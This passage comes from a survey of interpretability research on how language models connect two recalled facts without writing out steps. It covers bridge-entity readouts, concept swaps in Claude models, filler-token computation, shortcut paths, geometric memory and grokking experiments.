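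| Model (number of layers) | Bridge entity readable at the title, question answered correctly | Bridge entity readable at the title, question answered wrongly | Answer readable at "is", question answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
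| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

The figures are layers averaged over only the cases where Patchscopes found the name. For correctly answered questions, it found the bridge entity at the title 46 to 75 per cent of the time. In every model, the bridge entity appeared first on average, as stepwise recall predicts.

It is less clear how information passes between the two positions. Patchscopes sometimes detected Lennon at "is" as well. If the model copied Lennon there and then looked up his wife, he should appear at that position before she does. But in three of the six models, the intermediate concept appeared later than the answer on average, by more than four layers in Llama 3 70B. These averages come from different sets of questions, so they neither confirm nor rule out this copying.

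Biran and colleagues also blocked attention from "is" to the end of the title, seven layers at a time, to see whether the model lost the answer. They also used two methods to look for Lennon at "is", and at least one of the three methods detected a transfer in 78 to 97 per cent of correctly answered questions. But blocking attention cuts off everything at that position, including information about the song, so a model that links "Imagine" directly to Ono could lose the answer too. The other two methods only read the state, so none of the three can establish that the model used Lennon to find Ono.

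### Too late to be useful

The bridge entity was also readable in 41 to 78 per cent of the questions that models got wrong, so recalling Lennon is not enough. Biran and colleagues propose that the first hop sometimes finishes too late. If the fact about Lennon's wife is in the early layers, and his name reaches "is" only after those layers have run, the remaining layers can't retrieve it. The evidence from timing is mixed. In four of the six models the bridge entity appeared later when the answer was wrong, by three layers in Llama 3 8B but by only 0.2 in Llama 2 7B. In the other two it appeared slightly earlier.

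They tested the idea more directly with *back-patching*, which sends a state through some of the layers a second time. For example, the researchers could run the prompt, save the state that layer 20 produces at "is", and then run the same prompt again with the saved state in place of the one that layer 8 produces. The information in that state then goes through layers 9 to 20 again. The procedure brings in no outside information, and the researchers don't need to know who the bridge entity is.

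Back-patching repaired between 32 and 66 per cent of the wrong answers, depending on the model and on whether the patch was at the title or at "is". In Llama 2 13B, patches at "is" worked best when they moved a state from an upper layer to a low one. This fits the idea that the low layers hold facts that the upper layers lack.

The repair rates are based on a lenient criterion. A question counted as repaired if any pair of layers gave the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs, while an 80-layer model has 3,160. With so many attempts, some may succeed by luck, and only someone who knows the answer can tell which pair worked. Biran and colleagues accept that this is not a practical way to improve a model. Still, the results indicate that for many wrong answers, the model's own states contained enough information to produce the right one.

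This explanation lets us roughly estimate how often stepwise recall could work. Suppose a model stores each fact in one layer, and every layer is equally likely. Stepwise recall works only if the layer with Lennon's song comes before the layer with his marriage. With 32 layers, that is true of 496 of the 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible arrangements, or 48 per cent. In another 32, both facts share a layer, so the second lookup can't use the result of the first. Three facts would be in a usable order 15 per cent of the time, and four facts 3 per cent.

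Storing facts more than once would help a lot. If each of two facts has two copies at random depths, recall fails only when both copies of the second fact come before both copies of the first, which happens one time in six, ignoring ties.

Layer order alone can't explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet connected facts through countries more than 80 per cent of the time and through years less than 7 per cent. The model may hold more copies of facts about countries, or it may have some other problem with years. Experiments that force models to store facts in particular layers test the layer-order explanation more directly. *Back Attention*, by Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, gives a different account of multi-hop failures. It divides the recall of a single fact into four stages, two concerning the entity and two concerning the relation, and traces many of the failures to the last stage, in which the model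 extracts the attribute that the relation specifies.

### Replacing Texas

A sharper test is to replace the bridge entity with another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) did this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin".

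To find out what to exchange, the researchers needed a map of the computation. A single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so they trained a replacement for the feed-forward layers, built from 30 million *features*. Few features are active at once, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. The researchers calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others on this prompt, removed the weak influences, and grouped related features by hand. This produced an *attribution graph*, whose points are features and whose arrows are their effects on one another.

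In the Dallas graph, the features for Dallas activate those for Texas. The features for "capital" activate a group of features that promote naming a capital, and this group and the Texas features together promote "Austin". Another path runs from Dallas directly to "Austin". The model therefore used both stepwise recall and direct association on this question, and the balance between them may differ for other questions.

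The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude continued with something that wasn't a capital. They then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated California features taken from the same sentence about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento".

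The prompt still said Dallas, so a direct link from Dallas to Austin can't explain that answer. Claude must have a route by which the state determines the capital. It is harder to say how much this route normally contributes, because the researchers chose how strongly to activate California, and strong enough activation could overcome a direct link that ordinarily contributes much to the answer. Some replacement places, notably those that aren't US states, needed stronger activation than others.

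The method also leaves much of the forward pass unexplained. The replacement doesn't reproduce Claude exactly, and the differences go into *error nodes*, which the researchers can't interpret. They copy attention patterns from the original model and keep them fixed, so the graph can't explain why Claude moved information from one word to another. Part of the agreement between the graph and the interventions is automatic because the researchers hold some internal values fixed when they intervene, so they give most weight to changes in the model's output. They found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried and chose their published examples from those successes. The Dallas case shows that a two-step path can exist in a commercial model, but one prompt can't show how common such paths are.

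### Swapping at scale

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) extends the test to 50 two-hop questions. In one, replacing the intermediate concept "spider" with "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 legs to 6. The paper uses the Jacobian lens, which estimates what an internal state makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later in the text.

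To build the lens, the researchers measured how a small change to a layer's state alters the final layer's states at the same position and at all later ones. They averaged this effect over positions and over a thousand prompts, which gives a matrix Jₗ for each layer l. For a state h at that layer,

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jₗ h))

where norm again rescales the state. If Jₗ left the state unchanged, this would be the logit lens. The calculation also gives each word in the vocabulary its own direction in the model's state. To swap two concepts, the researchers exchange the amounts of the state that lie along their two directions, and they leave everything at right angles to those directions alone.

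For each of the 50 questions, the researchers replaced the bridge entity with a random one from the same category. The answer that fits the replacement became the model's top prediction in 54 per cent of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The swap might change the answer directly, without going through the animal, if the direction for "spider" contains a little of "8". To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves at different depths. If both swaps worked through the answer, they would take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet's successful trials, swapping the bridge entity took effect a median of about 17 per cent earlier, which is good evidence that the model uses the bridge entity before it has worked out the answer.

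The unsuccessful swaps are harder to interpret, because the model may have answered directly or the lens may have captured too little of the concept. The basic lens has directions only for concepts expressed as a single token, and in a related experiment swaps of number words often failed. So a 70 per cent success rate doesn't mean that the model answers the other 30 per cent without the bridge entity.

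The researchers also built a second representation of each bridge entity without using the lens, by averaging the model's states over prompts that imply the same concept in different ways. They then split it into a part that a combination of 25 lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. When they held the lens part fixed while swapping the remainder, the 28 per cent fell to 6 per cent. A method that reads a model's state could therefore detect the bridge entity from the larger part of its representation, which has little influence on the answer.

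The same internal concept can also serve several lookups. When a prompt mentioned France, swapping France for China inside the model changed its answers about the capital, language and continent to those for China. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. Memorised links from each question to each answer wouldn't produce this pattern. But these prompts named the concept, so they test only the second lookup.

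There is some evidence of longer sequences too. For the prompt "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answers 49. The lens ranked 21 first, then 42, then 49 at successive depths in the model, and activation patching confirmed that these depths mattered for the answer. The numbers in this problem were given in the prompt, whereas Liu and colleagues had found no such clear order for chains of four facts recalled from the weights.

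Finally, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at each token over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. With the widest range, Sonnet's accuracy on the two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, while its scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions barely changed. In its summary of the work, Anthropic says the model can recall simple facts without this part of its state. But on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, Sonnet scored well below an unmodified Haiku after the same removal. The drop on two-hop questions may therefore come partly from damage to recall, and not only from losing the link between the facts.

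### What a model computes over dots

Greenblatt's tests showed that meaningless filler after a question raises scores, but not what the model does with the extra positions. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked inside two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. In one of their two-hop questions, the model has to give the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana, and the bridge entity is Chandigarh. On questions like this, filler raised DeepSeek's score from 61 to 70 per cent and Kimi's from 69 to 75. Filler placed before the question didn't help, presumably because those positions come too early to contain anything about it.

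The researchers added up the logit lens's results across the filler positions and the upper half of the layers. On correctly answered letter questions, the bridge entity, in English or Chinese, was among the top two words 67 per cent of the time for DeepSeek and 62 per cent for Kimi. When the researchers gave the top 50 tokens to another language model and asked what the first model had been reasoning about, its two best guesses included the bridge entity at least 90 per cent of the time.

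The layout is clearest when a model has to add two recalled numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. In DeepSeek, one number was most readable in the first few filler tokens and the other in later ones. The total appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. Attention patterns were consistent with this layout. Without filler, the position that produces the answer gave up to 15.8 per cent of its attention to the question. With 100 dots as filler, that share fell to 3 or 4 per cent at the same layer, and 18 per cent went to the dots, which attended to the question.

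Brauer and colleagues tested whether the model uses the information held at the dots by copying it from one question to another. As a model reads, it stores a *key-value cache*, a record at each position of what later tokens can retrieve through attention. The researchers paired questions that add the same number to different facts, such as two people's ages at death, and copied the cache from one question (the donor) to the other at the dots only. With 100 dots, the donor question's answer rose from around 96th to around 11th in the model's ranking, and the model gave that answer in 13 per cent of cases.

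So the dots influence the answer, but this transplant doesn't isolate the recalled fact, since the dots might already contain the finished sum. A narrower transplant comes closer. In questions that add two facts, copying only the 12 positions where the first number was most often readable produced 93 per cent of the effect of copying the whole filler, while copying the other 41 did very little. The copied content still competes with the original question, which the model can read directly, and this may be why the answer rarely switched outright. Brauer and colleagues made these transplants on sums and on systems of equations. For the letter questions, they showed that Chandigarh is readable over the dots, but not that the model relies on the name being there.

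When DeepSeek solved systems of equations by writing out its steps, each intermediate value became readable just before the position where the model wrote it. With 25 filler dots instead, the values appeared in the same order of depth as in a single pass without filler, but were spread across more positions. This supports the view that filler gives a model more room for the same computation without adding sequential steps. The comparison was visual and covered only one type of task.

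The readings also help locate errors. When DeepSeek got the sum of two facts wrong, both numbers were still readable over the dots but the total was missing, so it had recalled the two facts and failed to add them.

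## When does a model go straight from the question to the answer?

In the Dallas example, Claude reached "Austin" both through Texas and along a direct path that skipped the state. Training can create such direct paths in at least three ways, and each needs its own test. The training text may mention the question's subject together with the answer. The model may arrange its concepts so that the answer always lies in the same direction from the subject. Or training may reduce a long chain of facts to one quick comparison or a simpler sum.

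### Answers the model has read

A model could answer a question about the citizenship of Twitter's chief executive without first identifying who runs the company, because "Twitter" and "United States of America" occur together so often. Ju, Chen and colleagues counted 35,435 such co-occurrences in Wikipedia for *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (2024). They checked 3,000 chains of two to four facts in the same way, and in more than two-thirds of them the first and last items occurred together at least once.

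Researchers can test whether a model uses such a link by changing a single fact in the model and asking the longer question again. Ju and colleagues illustrate this *editing test* with the continent that will host the next Olympic Games. In their example, the host was Japan, so the answer was Asia. If researchers edit the model's weights so that it names France as the host, a model that recalls the country and then the country's continent should change its answer to Europe, but one that links the Olympics directly to the continent will still answer "Asia".

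Ju and colleagues ran the test on two small open models, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B, with three editing methods. They asked about each edited chain in three different wordings. In 15 to 24 per cent of cases, depending on the model and method, the model still gave the old answer to at least one wording, even though it answered all the single-fact questions correctly after the edit. Other wrong answers were more common, appearing for at least one wording in 39 to 58 per cent of cases. The model answered at least one wording correctly in only 9 to 23 per cent of cases. The cases where it gave the old answer to all three wordings had the highest average co-occurrence counts.

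The old answer suggests a shortcut but doesn't prove one, because stepwise recall can produce it too. A model may hold several copies of a fact, and an edit may change only the copy that a direct question retrieves. The model would then name France when asked for the host country. When asked for the continent, it would retrieve Japan from another copy and then go from Japan to Asia. The link with co-occurrence favours the shortcut explanation, though subjects that appear often in the training text may also have more copies of their facts. Checking whether "Japan" is still readable inside the edited model would help to tell the two explanations apart. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) traces the study of these mechanisms to the discovery that edits to single facts don't carry over to multi-hop answers.

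Ju and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcuts by setting to zero the neurons that contributed most to the multi-hop answer, for chains whose ends occurred together more than ten times. The share of cases with the old answer then fell by between 0.5 and about 10 percentage points across both models and all three editing methods. The share with a correct answer rose by less than 3 points in every case but one, where it fell. So even where the shortcut was suppressed, the models seldom recalled the chain correctly instead.

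### Answers that lie in a fixed direction

A model can also have a direct route between two things that rarely appear together. Each token enters the first layer as a list of numbers called its *embedding*, which we can think of as a position in a space with many dimensions. In older models of word meaning, the shift from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the shift from "king" to "queen", so one relation corresponds to one fixed movement. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Apoorv Khandelwal and Ellie Pavlick asked whether two relations combined could also correspond to a single movement, such as from a film's title to its director's birth year.

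Khandelwal and Pavlick built 18 tasks in which a model saw ten examples and then a new input, without any relation being named. In one task, the examples paired titles with years, and the model had to complete *Cape Fear* with 1942, the year its director, Martin Scorsese, was born. The prompt never mentions a director, so its wording doesn't push the model towards an intermediate step. For Llama 3 with 3 billion weights, they kept the 12 tasks that had at least ten examples where the model got both single steps and the combination right.

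To tell whether the model went through the intermediate value or straight to the answer, the researchers used the logit lens to look for that value at every layer. They scored it by the inverse of its rank: 1 if it was the top word, 0.5 if it was second, and 0.1 if it was tenth. They used the highest score anywhere in the forward pass to measure whether the model had gone through the intermediate value.

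When the model had to give the Spanish word for an adjective's opposite, the English opposite showed up clearly before the Spanish word, but the director's name never became readable when the task was to give the director's birth year. Tasks with the same form could also differ. When the model had to add to a number and then double it, whether the intermediate number was visible depended on whether it had to add 10 or 100. Across all the tasks, 82 per cent of examples scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so relatively few fell in between.

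The logit lens can miss an intermediate value, so a low score doesn't prove that the model skipped a step. Khandelwal and Pavlick therefore copied internal states between tasks that share a first step. Suppose one prompt asks for the opposite of "bogus" in German and another asks for the opposite of "philosophical" in Spanish. They would take the state from the German prompt where "authentic" was most readable and copy it into the Spanish prompt. Such transplants made the equivalent of "auténtico" more likely. That word answers neither prompt, so the copied state must have contained the idea "authentic", which the model then translated. The transplants had clearly weaker effects where the intermediate value had not been readable. The evidence is best for the translation tasks, and the effects were smaller for questions about companies and their products.

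They then tested whether the layout of the embeddings predicts which route a model takes. For each task, they looked for one shift, b, that leads from every input x to its answer y:

output vector of y ≈ input embedding of x + b

They calculated the shift b from 100 examples and measured how close it came to the right answers on the remaining examples. The better a single shift fitted a task, the less visible the intermediate value was. The fit accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in visibility between tasks (r² = 0.65), and the average r² over five models was nearly the same.

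This is a strong correlation, but it comes from only a dozen tasks and partly depends on the measurement method. When a version of Patchscopes replaced the logit lens, the figure fell to 30 per cent. The fit may also reflect how similar a task's answers are. Birth years resemble one another much more than Spanish adjectives do, so a fixed shift could come close to the right year without representing anything about directors.

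Still, the result suggests why a model can answer some questions directly but work through others with the same structure in steps. Khandelwal and Pavlick propose that whatever a model represents well after training serves as a basic unit, and that the model works in steps only when no such unit covers the task. "Year in which the director of this film was born" could then be as basic to a model as "capital of this country", although a person would define it using two relations.

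### A long path in one comparison

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a puzzle that makes it easy to test whether training can also condense a chain of many links. The puzzle uses a *star graph*, which has a centre and several branches of equal length. The model is given the far end of one branch as its goal and has to write out the path from the centre to that point. The only decision is which branch to enter, because after the first step there is only one way forward. A solver could explore each branch until one reaches the goal, or it could start at the goal and trace the branch back to the centre, which involves no choices.

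The first step is the hardest to learn because a language model trains by predicting each point on the path while it can see the correct earlier points. It soon learns to predict each later point by following the only link that leads outwards from the one before. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the model can predict the later points this way, it learns nothing more about the goal from them. It must then learn to trace the whole path back from the goal using only whether its first step was right. When each prompt contains a new graph, models end up guessing that step, as *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also reports.

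In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to store a fixed star-shaped graph in their weights. The models were trained on every individual link, in both directions. They also learned to name the first step for three-quarters of the branches, and were then tested on the remaining branches, whose links they had only seen one at a time. Accuracy on these was as high as 100 per cent, and the graphs had up to 50,000 points. With 10,000 branches, a random guess would be right once in 10,000 attempts.

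This is surprising if a model stores each link as a separate entry, which Noroozizadeh and colleagues call *associative memory*. To find the first step, the model would have to look up the goal's neighbour, then that point's neighbour, and so on, all in one forward pass. It would also have to discover this procedure without any feedback on the steps in between. They argue that the models instead develop a *geometric memory*, in which the positions of the points reflect the shape of the whole graph. In their simplest forms, the two kinds of memory score the connection between points u and v like this:

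associative: score = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

geometric: score = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

Φ(u) is the embedding of u. In the associative version, the embeddings are arbitrary labels, and the matrix W records which pairs are linked. In the geometric version, the embeddings themselves encode the connections, so there is no separate matrix to record them.

For a small example, take a star with three branches, red, green and blue, each with three points numbered outwards from the centre. Suppose that training has placed the branches 120 degrees apart on a plane, with each point's number as its distance from the centre. R3, the end of the red branch, is then at (3, 0). The centre's neighbours are R1 at (1, 0), G1 at (−0.5, 0.87) and B1 at (−0.5, −0.87). To compare two points, we multiply their matching coordinates and add the results:

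R3 · R1 = 3

R3 · G1 = −1.5

R3 · B1 = −1.5

The first step towards R3 is R1, the centre's neighbour with the highest score. With separate lookups, the model would have to go from R3 to R2 and then to R1, and a branch of ten points would require nine lookups in a row. Comparing the neighbours' scores takes one step however long the branch is. The model must compare only the centre's neighbours, since R2 scores even higher than R1, but identifying them requires no steps along the branch.

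The trained models had this general kind of layout. The embedding of a branch's last point was closer to the embedding of that branch's first point than to those of other branches' first points. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the embeddings, so that the model couldn't rearrange the points, it failed to learn the task. Freezing the embeddings tests for this source of direct answers, as editing a fact tests for co-occurrence.

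The layout also appeared in models trained only on individual links, with no questions about paths. The researchers' partial explanation starts from the table of links, a matrix A that has a 1 for each linked pair. Multiplying A by itself gives the number of two-link routes between every pair of points, and further multiplications count longer routes. Each multiplication scales every independent pattern in the matrix (an *eigenvector*) by that pattern's own factor. If one pattern has a factor of 2 and another a factor of 1, the first will be 32 times as strong as the second after five multiplications. The strongest patterns in A therefore describe which points are connected over long distances. In a simplified two-layer model, these are the patterns that remain at the end of training.

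It is unknown why full transformers develop such a layout, as the study's title states. A lookup table would fit the training data equally well and is much easier to find. On a tiny star graph, storing the links in a table took two training steps, while learning the geometry took about 100.

A model with a geometric memory can also succeed on the test with new combinations of known facts, without recalling anything in between, so success is weaker evidence of stepwise recall than it seems. The filters that Yang and colleagues used to produce shortcut-free scores remove co-occurrence but can't remove this kind of memory.

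This geometry may not matter much for ordinary facts. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained small and mid-sized models from scratch on meaningless symbols and tested few kinds of graph. On large star-shaped graphs, the models had to be trained on each link in both directions, which ordinary text often doesn't provide. If geometry readily connected facts from ordinary text, the best models should have scored well above 8 per cent on the shortcut-free questions.

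### A sum in place of a chain

Models can also go straight to the answer of a calculation when all its numbers are in the prompt. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer version of GPT-2 to solve problems such as "a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b" by giving c immediately. To keep the numbers small, results wrapped around at 23, as hours on a clock do at 12.

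When the equations always appeared in the order of calculation, the model learned to work in steps. It was right every time on problems of up to five steps, the longest in its training, and nearly 90 per cent of the time on problems with seven. Lin and colleagues checked the steps by comparing problems that start differently but share a later intermediate value. For example, "a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5" and "a = 4 + 1, d = a + 10" both make d equal to 15. Swapping the model's internal states between two such problems affected the answer much less after the first two steps than during them, as expected if the later steps depend only on the value of d.

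A second model, trained on the same kind of problem but with the equations in varying orders, learned to add up the numbers with their signs. In the first example, this gives the correct value for c, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9, without the model having to work out a or b. The method fails if the second equation is "b = 3 − a", because subtracting a reverses the signs of the 6 and the 2. Problems that subtract a variable can therefore show whether a model is using this method. On five-step problems with the equations in order, the second model scored 92 per cent when no variable was subtracted, 20 per cent when one was, and 4 per cent, about what guessing would give, when two were. The first model's scores barely changed on the equivalent test.

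Large models from 2024 showed a similar pattern. On three-step problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 30 per cent when two of the equations subtracted a variable. Its accuracy was higher than 30 per cent even on nine-step problems when no variable was subtracted. A model that could carry out nine dependent steps in a single pass would be unlikely to struggle with three, so GPT-4o was probably adding up signed numbers on the longer problems. But 30 per cent is well above chance, so it may have worked through some of the harder problems in steps. Lin and colleagues did not examine its internal computations.

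Their evidence doesn't establish a permanent limit either. With the equations in order, a larger, pretrained version of GPT-2 scored about 25 per cent on the hardest five-step problems, and 47 per cent after training on ten times as many five-step patterns. The much newer Claude Opus 4.5 went through the intermediate results in order on "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which can't be solved by just adding up the numbers.

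### Failure or efficiency?

Ju et al. and Lin et al. regard these direct routes as a defect. A model that has stored only a conclusion can't revise it when one of the underlying facts changes, and a model that has learned only the signed sum will apply it where it doesn't hold. The output gives no sign of either error. Khandelwal and Pavlick add that a model that stores relations separately can combine them in ways it has never seen, whereas a stored combination is useful only for one question. They therefore expect stepwise processing to generalise better, but they did not test this.

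There is also a good case that direct routes are efficient. In Khandelwal and Pavlick's tasks, whether a model went through the intermediate value was only weakly related to its accuracy (r² = 0.22). A model that can skip a step also has more layers left for the rest of the problem. Similarly, a person who knows how to multiply can recall that 12 × 12 is 144 instead of working it out. Noroozizadeh and colleagues' models did more than recall their training examples. During training, they learned connections that no example stated, so the links were already joined before anyone asked a question. Cognitive scientists have proposed that people compress connections in a similar way, using a "successor representation" that encodes each place or concept partly by what tends to follow it.

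The signed sum shows that which of these views is right depends on the case. When no variable is subtracted, the signed sum is a correct simplification that a good student would use too. But the student can also notice when a variable is subtracted and go back to working in steps, which Lin and colleagues' second model mostly could not do. A direct route is harmless as long as the model has another route for the cases where the direct one fails, and can give that other route priority.

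It is less clear how a geometric memory responds when a fact changes, but Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that it is harder to edit because each point's position depends on many links at once. Claude had two routes from Dallas to Austin, one through Texas and one direct. If Texas moved its capital to Houston and Anthropic edited only that fact, the route through Texas would lead to Houston, while the direct route would still favour Austin.

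## Why can a model know two facts and still fail to connect them?

Stepwise recall takes more than knowing both facts. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" this way, a model has to look up Lennon's wife partway through a forward pass, using an internal state that represents Lennon, because his name isn't in the text. Training on the sentence "John Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono" doesn't obviously teach this, because that sentence contains his name. Whether a model learns it anyway depends on the rest of its training data, which outsiders usually can't check. Researchers therefore train models on invented facts, so they know every sentence in the training data.

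### Composition that arrives late

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer on an invented world of 2,000 entities. Each entity had 20 relations to randomly chosen others, and the model saw all 40,000 of these single facts. It also saw two-hop examples, which gave a starting entity, two relations and the answer, but left out the bridge entity between them. These examples used only 95 per cent of the facts, and the model saw the other 5 per cent only as single facts.

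After about 14,000 training steps, the model got more than 99 per cent of its training examples right. Until then it had never answered more than 9.2 per cent of new two-hop questions correctly, even when it had been trained on combining the facts involved. The researchers kept training it, and after about 50 times as many steps its accuracy on these questions had risen to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call such a jump, long after a model has fitted its training data, *grokking*.

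Wang and colleagues explain the jump by how much the model has to store. Their training data had 7.2 two-hop examples for each of the 38,000 facts used in them, so a model that memorises everything must store 38,000 facts and 273,600 examples, or 311,600 items. A model that composes facts needs at most two copies of each, or 76,000 items. Training usually includes *weight decay*, which pushes weights towards small values and so favours the solution that stores less. Increasing weight decay made the jump happen earlier, as did adding more two-hop examples per fact. With 18 examples per fact, the model reached 96.7 per cent accuracy on new questions before it had finished fitting its training data. Increasing the number of facts without changing this ratio made no such difference.

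The researchers then used the logit lens and activation patching to see what had changed inside the model. In the finished model, the lower layers recall the bridge entity at the first relation, and the layers above the fifth combine it with the second relation to recall the answer. The bridge entity was already readable at layer 5 before the jump, but replacing the state there had very little effect on the answer. The model was probably recalling most answers directly then, so a readable bridge entity did not show that it was combining the two facts.

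The model never improved on two-hop questions built from the facts that had appeared only individually in training, even after 2 million steps. Wang and colleagues conclude that nothing in training led the model to store those facts in its upper layers, where the second lookup takes place. It still recalled them correctly from its lower layers when asked directly.

A companion experiment supports this explanation. The researchers trained the same kind of model to compare two entities, for instance to say which of two people is younger. The comparison also requires two facts, but neither depends on the other, so the lower layers can recall both ages at once and the upper layers only need to compare them. After a similar delay, the model could also compare people whose ages it had never used in a comparison.

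In a harder version, the researchers withheld some people's ages and gave only comparisons between them and others. To compare two such people, a solver would have to find two intermediaries among hundreds of connected facts. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now long out of date, did little or no better than guessing with the facts in the prompt, while the small trained model scored 99.3 per cent. The small model had worked out most of the missing ages during training, so it didn't need to search for intermediaries when asked.

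### Russ, Hay and Showing

Wang's model was tiny and was trained only on facts about an invented world. For *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans took models already trained on ordinary text (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o) and trained them further on invented facts. This further training is called *fine-tuning*.

The researchers invented 693 triplets, each consisting of two spouses and the second spouse's birth city. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 triplets, the models learned both single facts and the answer to the two-hop question "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with and without written reasoning steps. For the other 243, they learned only the single facts, and the two-hop questions were kept for testing. Every question and answer appeared in 30 wordings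 so that the models would learn the facts rather than particular sentences.

All four models recalled the single facts and could usually connect them in a chain of thought. Without a chain of thought, their two-hop answers were no better than chance. The researchers could measure answer probabilities in two of the models, and both assigned the right city about the same probability as a city from another triplet, so there was no sign of partial success either.

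Storing the facts in the wrong order of layers can't alone explain the models' failure. If the order were random, about half of the pairs should still have worked. The researchers also tried to impose the right order in Llama by training only the lower layers on the marriages, then only layers further up on the birthplaces, and finally all layers on the two-hop questions. Two-hop performance stayed close to chance, but this staged training also damaged recall of the single facts, which makes the test somewhat less conclusive.

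Next, they tried to teach Llama the intermediate step by adding a training signal. It rewarded the model when its state at the end of "Russ's spouse", after layer 10, either favoured "Hay" as an output or resembled the embedding of "Hay". The model learned this for the triplets in its two-hop training but not for the others, and its two-hop answers didn't improve. So the experiment doesn't show whether recalling Hay correctly would have been enough for the model to answer the two-hop question.

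Llama could often connect the facts when both had appeared in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt, mixed with ten irrelevant triplets. Neither result is strong evidence that it can recall the facts one after the other from its weights. As Balesni and colleagues point out, a document that mentions Russ and then Showing can teach the model to predict the city directly from Russ, and a model given the facts in the prompt doesn't need to recall them.

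In the third change, the researchers taught Llama only one new fact, such as that an invented person's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked a question that also required a fact it should already have known, such as who created Scala. Across 17 sets of such facts, Llama answered about 20 per cent of the two-hop questions correctly without writing out steps. It knew the new facts almost perfectly but only about 65 per cent of the old ones, which limited how many questions it could get right. This test is more informative because no text from Llama's original training could have linked the invented person to Scala's creator, so a memorised link can't explain the correct answers.

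Balesni and colleagues were surprised that a model could combine one new fact with a fact from pretraining when it had failed to combine two new facts. They suggest that the bridge entity has to play two roles. "Russ's spouse is Hay" teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an output, while "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it what to do when "Hay" is an input. Nothing in training requires the internal state that produces the name to work as an input as well. A chain of thought avoids this problem because the model writes the name down and then reads it. This explains why two new facts fail, but not why a fact from pretraining is any different.

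### It depends on the second fact

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (August 2026) offers an answer. Zili Zhang and colleagues rebuilt Wang's world with 38,000 *practised* facts, which appear in two-hop training examples, and 2,000 *isolated* facts, which appear in training only on their own. Researchers call these in-distribution and out-of-distribution facts. Wang had tested only questions in which both facts were practised or both were isolated. Zhang's group also tested questions that combined one of each.

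| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary transformer | Looped transformer, invented facts | Looped transformer, Wikidata facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect after long training | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | Improves, but later | 97% | 98% |
| Practised | Isolated | Near chance | 97% | 79% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance | 84% | 66% |

So an isolated fact can serve as the first hop but not as the second. In the Lennon example, a model that has used Lennon's marriage as a second hop in training can learn about a new Lennon song and name the performer's wife. Without that training, it fails even with familiar songs. The Scala experiment fits this pattern because the new fact was the first hop. The second came from pretraining, where the text may well have mentioned Scala's creator in sentences that only described the language. With Russ and Hay, the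 second fact was always isolated.

To find out why an isolated first fact can work, Zili Zhang and colleagues tested whether an entity has the same internal representation however the model arrives at it. In our example, the test would take the question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" and replace the layer-5 state that represents Lennon with the Lennon state from a different single fact, such as who wrote the book *In His Own Write*. If the model still answers "Yoko Ono", the two states are interchangeable. The researchers also took the state at the second relation from a question with a different answer, so that the model couldn't reuse an answer it had already computed.

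Early in training, such swaps usually failed. Swaps from practised facts began to succeed when accuracy rose on questions made of two practised facts. Swaps from isolated facts succeeded later, when accuracy rose on questions that begin with an isolated fact. The swaps show that the second lookup could use a Lennon state from elsewhere, but the match in timing doesn't prove that shared representations cause the improvement.

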